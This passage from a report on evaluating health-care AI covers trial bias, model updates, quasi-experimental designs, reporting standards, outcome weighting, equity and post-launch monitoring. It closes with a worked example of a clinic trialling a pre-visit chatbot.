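| Keen users analysed | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
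| Casual users analysed | 10 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Satisfied, among those analysed | 36 of 50 (72%) | 44 of 70 (63%) |
| Satisfied, among all 100 | 56% | 56% |

The new chatbot looks nine points worse only because it engaged more people. In the real trial, the bias could have gone in either direction, and it is impossible to tell which from the published figures.

The standard protection is intention-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned. Tan and colleagues used a modified version limited to people who had a substantive conversation, because people who never used the chatbot had no opinion of it to report. Outcomes available for everyone avoid this problem. *Directional AI Advice* took prescriptions and tests from hospital records, whether or not the patient had opened the chatbot. It lacked data only for the 6.6 percent of appointments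 that patients missed, a share that was similar in each group.

Agweyu and colleagues excluded 306 patients at Penda who had seen officers from both arms. If the AI prompted officers to ask a colleague about worrying cases, this exclusion would have removed some of the sickest patients from the AI arm. A further 254 patients saw more than one officer in the same arm, 130 with AI and 124 without. These numbers are close, which suggests that the AI did not greatly change how often officers involved a colleague.

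### When the model changes

The Penda trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026. By then GPT-4o was well behind newer models. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark", meaning it describes one system at one time. Products can also change during a trial. Brodeur's team switched AMIE's model themselves, but Afshar and Baumann could not control updates to the scribe and were not guaranteed notice of them.

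Researchers can freeze the version of the AI system they are studying. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) did this in most of its tests of TrialGPT 2.0, which matches patients to clinical trials, by fixing the code, instructions, model and settings in advance. It recommends treating any substantive change as a new system that needs local testing before clinical use. Freezing the version makes clear which system the results apply to, but clinics may no longer be able to buy that version when the results appear. It may also mean withholding a safety update from patients in the trial.

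Another option is to test a class of systems, for example any AI scribe that meets certain requirements. The UCLA trial partly did this by testing two scribes. Only one measurably saved time on notes, so some effects may be specific to the product.

*Directional AI Advice* tested six other models. All of them recommended diagnostic tests freely, but they recommended medicines without any warning in 10 to 56 percent of mentions, depending on the model. The rise in testing found in the experiment might therefore occur with other chatbots, but the fall in prescriptions could depend on the model. Researchers can run this kind of check in days when a new version appears, but it shows only what the model writes, not how patients respond.

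The third option is to randomise continuously. A health service keeps a small random share of patients on usual care, gives the rest the current version, and starts a new comparison with each update. Suppose a service has 1,000 patients a day and keeps 10 percent on usual care. If patients' outcomes are independent, it could detect a fall in a bad outcome from 2.0 to 1.5 percent after about 67 days. An equal split would take about 22 days but would leave half of the patients without the AI. Continuous randomisation is practical only where software can assign each patient separately, and it may be too slow if the developer updates the model every month. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that randomised trials of continuously learning systems are lacking.

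Researchers might shorten each new trial by reusing data from earlier ones. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for models that flag high-risk patients. If the old and new versions of a model flag the same patient, the earlier trial already shows what happens to such patients, so the new trial mainly needs to recruit patients whom only the new version flags. In simulated breast cancer screening trials, this cut recruitment by 46.6 percent and saved more than $2.8 million. The saving depends on how often the versions agree, and agreement between pairs of models on the highest-risk 5 percent of patients ranged from 2.5 to 64.8 percent.

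The method would be hard to apply to dialogue because two versions of a chatbot almost never write the same reply, whereas a risk model's output is a yes or a no. Researchers could define agreement as giving the same triage advice, but differences in tone and questions might still affect whether the patient follows it. Nercessian and colleagues also assume that clinicians comply with the model, but at Penda, officers fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts.

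### Alternatives to a standard trial

Health services often introduce AI without consulting researchers first. Evaluators can still estimate its effect, but each method depends on an assumption that they cannot fully test with the data.

| Method | What the evaluator compares | Main assumption | Example in health-care AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interrupted time series | The trend before and after the launch | The old trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at the same time | Would suit the launch of a scribe to 2,400 clinicians on one day |
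| Difference-in-differences | The change among users and the change among non-users | Both groups would have changed equally without the AI | Scribes at five American academic centres |
| Randomised encouragement | People who were and were not offered the AI | The offer affects outcomes only by leading people to use the AI | Pre-visit chatbot in Sichuan |
| Target trial emulation | Users and similar non-users in existing records | The records include everything that affects both use and outcome | No completed example for AI dialogue found |

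**Interrupted time series.** A system-wide launch leaves no comparison group. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) examines the feasibility of such a launch at an American health system that made an AI scribe available to more than 2,400 clinicians on 15 January 2025. To estimate the launch's effect, an evaluator could project the earlier trend forward and compare it with what happened. Suppose time on notes fell steadily from 60 to 54 minutes a day in the year before a launch and averaged 48 in the six months after it. Comparing the two periods' averages (57 and 48) suggests the scribe saved nine minutes. But if the earlier trend had continued, the average would have fallen to 52.5, so the estimated effect is 4.5 minutes. The method would work badly for complaints to the NHS, because the recent rise in AI-written letters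 could distort the trend.

A **difference-in-differences** study uses a group that did not get the AI to estimate what would have changed anyway. Suppose scribe users' time on notes falls from 80 to 66 minutes a day, while other clinicians' time falls from 60 to 56. Users still spend more time on notes, but their time fell by 14 minutes and the others' by 4, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 10 minutes a day. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues used this method in their study of scribes. Like the before-and-after surveys of scribe users, it can mislead if clinicians sign up during an unusually bad period. An evaluator should check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate before the launch.

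The method can't correct for choices that clinicians make visit by visit. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, attending physicians at Stanford decided at each visit whether to use the scribe. If they reserved it for long, complicated histories, visits with the scribe would involve more documentation even if the scribe saved time. Comparing all visits handled by physicians with access to the scribe with all visits handled by those without access would avoid this problem.

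**Randomised encouragement.** When researchers can't make people use a chatbot or stop them from using it, they can randomly choose whom to offer it to. *Directional AI Advice* compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. Dividing the 4.6-point fall in prescriptions by the 17.1 percent take-up gives an effect of about 27 points on the patients who used the chatbot, provided the offer affected nobody else.

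That condition might not hold exactly, because the hospital also sent a message encouraging patients to use the tool before the visit, and some might have prepared without opening the chatbot. If so, the 27-point estimate is too high or too low. The estimate also applies only to people who use a chatbot when offered one. In Sichuan, these people were more often young, male and employed. Low take-up also means the trial needs more patients. Here it dilutes the effect about sixfold, so the trial needs about 34 times as many patients (1/0.171²) as one in which everybody uses the chatbot.

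In **target trial emulation**, the evaluator writes the protocol for the trial they would have liked to run, then follows it as closely as existing records allow. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* lists what the protocol must specify, including who is eligible, the strategies to compare, when follow-up starts, the outcomes and the analysis. For AI, the protocol must also define the action that the output triggers, such as moving a patient to intensive care after an alert.

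Starting follow-up at the wrong time can bias a comparison of chatbot users with non-users. Suppose an evaluator counts anyone who used the chatbot within 30 days of falling ill as a user. Someone admitted to hospital on the second day has had little time to use it and will usually count as a non-user, so the chatbot appears to prevent admissions. The evaluator can remove most of this bias by starting each person's follow-up on the day they first log in to the clinic's portal and classifying them by whether they use the chatbot that day. Worried people may still be more likely to open the chatbot, and this method does not correct for that difference.

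The review *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* expresses "cautious optimism" about emulation when it can match the trial closely. But only 35 percent of the emulations were registered, so readers often could not tell whether researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) treats emulation alone as only supportive evidence because of unmeasured differences between groups. It recommends calculating how large such a difference would have to be to overturn the result.

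### Trials or routine monitoring

Thirunavukarasu argued in 2023 that well-designed randomised trials are the only acceptable justification for deploying language models in care. The two Chinese studies of pre-visit chatbots give this some support. The survey was favourable, and a hospital relying on it alone could easily have expected a benefit that the randomised experiment did not find.

*The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* would require trials for some systems but not others. It argues that triage systems need them because an error can stop a patient from getting care, but that INTERNIST-1, an early rule-based diagnostic program, did not because it essentially replaced a doctor's search of the literature. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a language model. Penda's tool also only gives clinicians information, yet its effect on patients was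 uncertain enough to need a trial of more than 9,000 people.

The main objection to a trial for every system is practical. *Position* (2026), a paper on how developers train medical AI, agrees with Joshi and colleagues that trials of every AI deployment may be too expensive to be feasible. Trials are also too small to detect rare harms, a limitation that Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge in their own trial. A health system that monitors millions of conversations could find a harm that affects one patient in 50,000. While researchers prepare a trial, patients also continue to use public chatbots that nobody is evaluating.

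Supporters of trials can reply that monitoring often relies on whatever is easy to count. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that trials face a similar problem. Outcomes close to the AI's output are easier to attribute to the AI, while outcomes such as death matter more but have many other causes. Randomisation balances those other causes between groups if the trial is large enough, whereas monitoring without a comparison group cannot separate their effects from the AI's.

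The Wisconsin team combined the two approaches. During the trial, it also applied difference-in-differences to routine documentation measures over rolling two-week periods to look for sudden changes in the software's effect. A significant change prompted an investigation. The health system has since extended the scribe to 556 clinicians.

A randomised trial is most necessary before a health service first relies on a system whose mistakes nobody will catch in time, such as a chatbot that tells patients whether to seek care. For later versions, comparative monitoring is a reasonable substitute if the system's role stays the same and some patients or clinicians still get usual care or the older version. The comparison is much stronger if they are chosen at random, which can often be done easily. The health system that gave its scribe to 2,400 clinicians on one day could have run a stepped-wedge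 trial by randomly assigning start dates over two months, and everyone would still have received the software.

### Reporting standards

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials to cover trials of AI. Researchers have to state which version of the AI they used, what data it received, how people used its output and what errors it made. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which researchers write before the trial. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI, and the Wisconsin team followed SPIRIT-AI.

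DECIDE-AI (2022) applies before a large trial, when a small number of clinicians or patients first use an AI decision-support system in real care. Researchers who follow it report on safety, errors and how people work with the system. The AMIE study was at about this stage, but Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for studies of language models in health care.

These checklists make a trial easier to judge, but a badly designed trial can satisfy all of them. Registration lets readers compare the plan with what happened, which a checklist can't do. Chen (2025), in *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare*, registered the Sichuan experiment with 210 doctors and a two-week intervention. The published version had 179 doctors and lasted a month. Extending a trial is acceptable in itself, but it would be a serious fault if researchers did it because the early results had fallen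 just short of significance, so they should report when and why they changed the plan.

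## Combining the measures in one evaluation

A registered plan also has to specify how the evaluator will reach an overall conclusion if some measures improve and others don't. Suppose a clinic adds a chatbot, and a year later patients are happier and visits are shorter, but patients are no healthier. The chatbot succeeds under some rules for combining these results and fails under others, so an evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the results can decide which conclusion to report.

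### Four ways to reach a verdict

| Method | Verdict on this clinic | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One primary outcome, the rest secondary | Failure if the primary outcome is health, success if it is visit length | Harm or benefit on every other measure |
| Composite score | Success under most weights | Harm on one measure that gains on others cancel out |
| No worse on safety, better on something else | Success if the data rule out more than a small harm | Harm smaller than the agreed margin |
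| Scorecard without a total | None | The weights that each reader applies |

Choosing one primary outcome protects against chance findings. If an AI system has no effect and the evaluator tests ten independent measures at the 5 percent level, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will look significant. But the choice of outcome can also determine which system succeeds. The UCLA trial of AI scribes used time spent writing notes as its primary outcome, and Nabla succeeded while DAX failed. If the trial had used work exhaustion instead, DAX would have succeeded and Nabla would have narrowly failed.

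A composite score is a weighted sum of the measures. The next table compares three hypothetical chatbots with usual care. The figures are in standard deviations, and positive numbers are improvements (for cost, a saving).

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient experience | +0.30 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Health | 0 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Staff well-being | +0.20 | 0 | +0.30 |
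| Cost | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **+0.15** | **+0.04** | **+0.20** |
| **Total with 70% on health, 10% on each of the others** | **+0.06** | **+0.14** | **+0.02** |

Chatbot C makes patients' health worse but still has the highest total score when all measures are weighted equally. Its total stays positive even when health gets 70 percent of the weight. Net monetary benefit is also a composite measure, which weights health by the monetary value of a QALY. It leaves out anything that is neither health nor money, such as whether clinicians find their work meaningful.

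The third method sets a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest worsening on a measure that the evaluator will tolerate. The system passes if the confidence interval excludes anything worse than the margin and the system is clearly better on another measure. At Penda, the confidence interval for the adjusted estimate ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. With a margin of 5 extra failures per 1,000, AI Consult would have passed on safety. It would have failed on the raw counts, which are compatible with about 7 extra failures per 1,000 even before accounting for clustering. An evaluator therefore has to choose both the margin and the analysis in advance.

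Small tolerated harms can also accumulate. If each new version of a model only has to be almost as good as the last, five updates that each add 4 failures per 1,000 would raise a 2 percent failure rate to 4 percent. Comparing every version with usual care prevents this.

Setting a non-inferiority margin partly means deciding how much health benefit is worth giving up to save money. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last updated in 2022) allows cost-effectiveness analysis of tools with "marginally lower benefits for significantly lower costs".

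A scorecard lists every result and leaves the weighing to the reader. When an evaluator can't express the outcomes in QALYs, NICE accepts an economic version called a cost-consequences analysis, which reports the effects "without aggregation". This keeps the disagreement visible, but a hospital manager and a patient can read the same scorecard and each conclude that it supports them. Some rows may also measure nearly the same thing. In the PreA trial, patients' scores for satisfaction and ease of communication were almost identical, so listing both makes one gain look like two. "No significant difference" in the health row looks reassuring even if the trial was too small to detect serious harm, so each row needs a confidence interval.

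For most AI dialogue, it is probably best to report results in a scorecard and base the decision on a non-inferiority rule. But a developer who claims that a system improves health should have to show that it does.

### Whether health comes first, and who decides

The non-inferiority rule gives health priority over the other aims, which is an old point of disagreement. Berwick and colleagues left the aims unranked, whereas Bodenheimer and Sinsky put population health first. The argument for ranking health first is that patients seek care mainly to get better, and that a chatbot's pleasant manner could otherwise make up for missed diagnoses in the evaluation. The argument against is that most patients in primary care recover anyway, so a rule that required better health would reject nearly every tool there, including one that reduced exhausted doctors' evening work without harming patients.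 The non-inferiority rule is a compromise, since it doesn't require a tool to improve health but rejects one that makes health worse, whatever its other benefits. It works only if the evaluation is large enough to detect that harm.

Weeks and colleagues, who judge AI by the quadruple aim, don't say whether advancing three of the four aims is enough. They add that a buyer should count the long-term cost of monitoring and redeveloping a model, because an effective model changes how people behave, which can make the model out of date.

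*An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025), from the US National Academy of Medicine, asks developers to balance the needs of everyone involved and to acknowledge conflicts openly. It puts equity, well-being and the advancement of health care first when needs conflict. These priorities don't help much when patients' well-being conflicts with clinicians' well-being.

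Payers decide what to buy, regulators decide what may be sold, and clinicians decide whether to use it. Patients have the least say in these decisions, though they bear most of the harm. The National Academy of Medicine cites a review which found that patients' perspectives appeared half as often as clinicians' in studies of diagnostic AI.

When researchers ask the British public, people put safety before speed. Digital Health's *Support for NHS tech and AI is not evenly distributed, finds study* describes a Health Foundation survey in which 70 percent preferred having a human check AI outputs to getting faster results, and 72 percent wanted strong evidence even if it slowed the introduction of new tools. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports a similar conclusion from workshops with 78 people. These answers suggest that patients would give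 shorter visits little weight, though someone who has waited three weeks for an appointment might give them more. A clinic could reasonably let patients set the margin for harm, clinicians the limit on extra work and the payer the limit on cost, as long as all three are set before the launch.

### Measuring equity

To measure equity, an evaluator has to break down the results by language, age, income and access to technology. Clinics rarely record income, but the average income of the patient's neighbourhood is a rough substitute. Clinics can assess access to technology by asking patients at booking whether they have a suitable phone and whether they need help using it.

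Comparing outcomes only among people who used the chatbot can miss a gap caused by unequal use. Suppose 70 of every 100 English speakers complete the chatbot's interview, but only 30 of every 100 other patients do, and everyone who completes it feels 10 points better prepared. The chatbot works equally well for everyone who completes the interview, but the average gain is 7 points across all English speakers and 3 across all other patients, so the gap between the groups grows by 4 points. To see this, the evaluator has to count how many people in each group were offered the chatbot, started the interview, finished it and came to the appointment. NICE asks companies to estimate use by subgroup beforehand, allowing for digital literacy, internet connection and access to devices.

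Whether this chatbot passes depends on the standard. It leaves nobody worse off, so it meets the principle from the public workshops that AI should not result in worse care for any group. But it fails the standard of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body that advised the UK regulator, which is that AI should reduce inequality gaps.

Evaluations of systems that sort patients by urgency also need to check whether error rates differ between patient groups. In its evidence to the commission, the Faculty of Public Health asked for several fairness measures, which can't all be satisfied at once. Suppose 10 percent of older patients and 2 percent of younger ones need urgent care, and a chatbot catches 90 percent of urgent cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others in both groups. The chatbot satisfies equalised odds, because its error rates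 are the same for both groups, but not demographic parity, because it flags 18 percent of older patients and 11.6 percent of younger ones. Half of the flagged older patients need urgent care, compared with only 16 percent of the flagged younger ones. Equalised odds seems the most sensible of these measures for triage, because older patients in this example are more likely to need urgent care, so more of them should get it.

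Differences in benefit are harder to detect when a group is small. If a tenth of patients need an interpreter, showing that the chatbot's benefit differs between them and other patients takes about 11 times as many patients as showing an average benefit of the same size, so evaluators also need to listen to individual reports. In Healthcare Innovation's *AI Code of Conduct Addresses Patient Engagement, Performance Monitoring* (2025), Andrew Bindman of Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, says clinicians noticed that a documentation tool performed inconsistently in visits not held in English. Special tests confirmed this, and Kaiser Permanente stopped using the tool in those visits until the vendor had fixed the problem. Bindman gave no figures, but acting on clinicians' reports by testing the tool and then suspending it where it failed is a good model for evaluators.

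### What official frameworks ask for after launch

NICE expects the company and the evaluator to agree on a plan for collecting data once a tool is in use, including how many people use it and what happens to them. For AI, the plan should also cover how often the model will change, how the company will detect declining performance in particular groups, whether anyone independent reviews the changes, and who will be told about them. If the tool's intended purpose changes, it needs a new evaluation. Before launch, a clinic can run the AI in "silent mode", where it processes local data but nobody acts on its output. That would work for a tool like Penda's but not for a chatbot, because a chatbot can't hold a conversation without showing someone its replies.

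The framework is voluntary, and it requires more evidence for riskier tools. Software that only saves staff time is in the lowest tier. A chatbot that uses patients' symptoms to guide diagnosis or triage is in the highest tier, where the company must show that it is effective.

The National Academy of Medicine asks health systems to monitor performance continuously and to correct or withdraw tools that deteriorate. It also asks them to report harms as well as successes, look regularly for new disparities, survey staff, and check whether clinicians have come to rely too much on the AI. Its code covers the quadruple aim more fully than NICE's framework, but it is deliberately general and sets no threshold for unacceptable deterioration.

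Regulators are moving in the same direction. The UK commission's September 2026 report recommended continuous monitoring in real use, a public way to look up safety incidents, and staged authorisation (Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). A new model would first work under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as it proved safe. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October and promised a draft plan by the end of 2026 and a full one by spring 2027 (pharmaphorum, *UK backs all health AI proposals in commission report*, 2026). So British clinics don't yet have detailed rules to follow.

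In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required makers of AI tools that predict sepsis to have a plan for managing the tools' performance after launch, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The FDA has also asked for views on how to measure AI devices in real use. The American Hospital Association replied that oversight should concentrate on higher-risk devices, 24x7 reports. In Europe, manufacturers of medical devices must already monitor them after sale, and the EU's AI Act will add similar duties for high-risk systems, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Logging and incident management*. These duties fall mainly on manufacturers, and many apply only if the software counts as a medical device, so a clinic still has to choose its own measures and thresholds.

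### A clinic adds a pre-visit chatbot

Suppose a clinic with 20,000 consultations a year buys a chatbot that interviews patients before the visit and sends the clinician a summary. For the first year, the booking system offers it to a random half of patients, which gives about 10,000 consultations in each group. The thresholds in this table are illustrative.

| Aim | Measure | Source | Timing | Pause or stop if |
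| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient experience | Share who say the clinician understood why they came | Text survey after the visit | Quarterly | The share is clearly more than 5 points below usual care |
| Population health | Treatment failure: emergency visit, admission or worsening within 14 days | Records, and a message to every patient | Quarterly | Failures are clearly more common, or the chatbot contributes to one serious harm |
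| Staff well-being | Time in the record system after hours | System logs | Monthly | It rises by 15 minutes a day for two months |
| Cost per person | Visits, tests and software per registered patient | Clinic and payer records | At 6 and 12 months | Tests rise by more than 2.5 per 100 visits without finding more disease |
| Equity | Completion and all of the above, by language, age, area income and digital access | Records and a question at booking | Monthly | Any group completes the interview less than half as often as average |

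If each clinician sees 20 patients a day, the clinic has only four or five full-time clinicians. With so few, burnout questionnaire scores would depend mostly on who had a bad month, so the logs and the clinicians' own accounts are more useful. Each clinician sees patients from both groups, so staff outcomes have to be compared before and after the AI is introduced.

Tests are easier. If a fifth of visits normally lead to one, 10,000 consultations per group are enough to detect a rise of about 1.6 points. For treatment failure, the clinic assumes a rate of 2 percent and sets a non-inferiority margin of 0.6 points, or 6 extra failures per 1,000. The number of consultations needed per group is:

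n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.006² ≈ 8,500

Repeated checks need stricter limits than a single check. Four quarterly tests at the usual 5 percent level would give about a 13 percent chance of a false alarm over the year.

### A control chart for complaints

Complaints are too rare for a quarterly comparison, but the clinic can plot them on a control chart, which shows whether a monthly count is outside the range that chance would normally produce. At 2 complaints per 1,000 consultations, the clinic expects 40 a year, or 3.3 a month. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of its average, here 1.83. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations ("three sigma") above the average:

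3.33 + 3 × 1.83 ≈ 8.8

A month with 9 or more complaints is therefore a signal to investigate. The table shows how well this works.

| True complaints per 1,000 consultations | Expected per month | Chance of 9 or more in a month | Average wait for a signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (no change) | 3.3 | 0.7% | 11 years |
| 3 | 5.0 | 6.8% | 15 months |
| 4 | 6.7 | 23% | 4 months |
| 6 | 10.0 | 67% | 6 weeks |

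The chart rarely gives a false alarm, but it is slow to detect anything but a very large rise in complaints. It is even slower during the trial, when only half of patients are offered the chatbot. If the chatbot doubles complaints in that half, the rate for the whole clinic rises only to 3 per 1,000, which takes 15 months to detect on average. A separate chart for the offered group, with a signal at 6 complaints, would take about 8 months, and the clinic would still have to read every complaint letter.

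The monthly lower limit would be below zero, so no single month could show an improvement. Even a month without complaints would happen by chance about once every 28 months. A yearly count is more useful because 21 or fewer complaints would fall below its lower limit. If the chatbot halved complaints for the whole clinic, the yearly count would have about a two in three chance of being that low.

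The chart is also reliable only if nothing else changes the complaint rate. Complaints about English general practice rose by 71 percent in four years. If this clinic's complaints rose as much, it would expect 5.7 a month and get a false alarm about every eight months, so it should update the average using data from clinics that don't use the chatbot.

### Reading a mixed result

Suppose that at the end of the year, more patients say the clinician understood them, visits are a minute shorter, tests have not increased, and treatment failure is 2.0 percent in both groups. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in failures extends about 0.4 percentage points on either side of zero, within the 0.6-point margin. The chatbot has therefore passed by the rule the clinic set in advance, and the minute saved per visit adds up to about 167 hours over 10,000 visits.

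But the comparison is between patients who were offered the chatbot and patients who were not. If only half of those offered it used it, an increase of 0.4 percentage points across the group could be 0.8 points among users, which is over the margin. Low use can therefore make a harmful chatbot look safe. At the 17 percent take-up in the Sichuan experiment, a chatbot that doubled its users' failure rate from 2 to 4 percent would raise the group's average only to 2.34 percent. With 10,000 consultations per group, about 65 percent of patients offered the chatbot would have to use it for this result to rule out more than 6 extra failures per 1,000 users. If fewer use it, the clinic should continue the random offer for longer before giving the chatbot to everyone.
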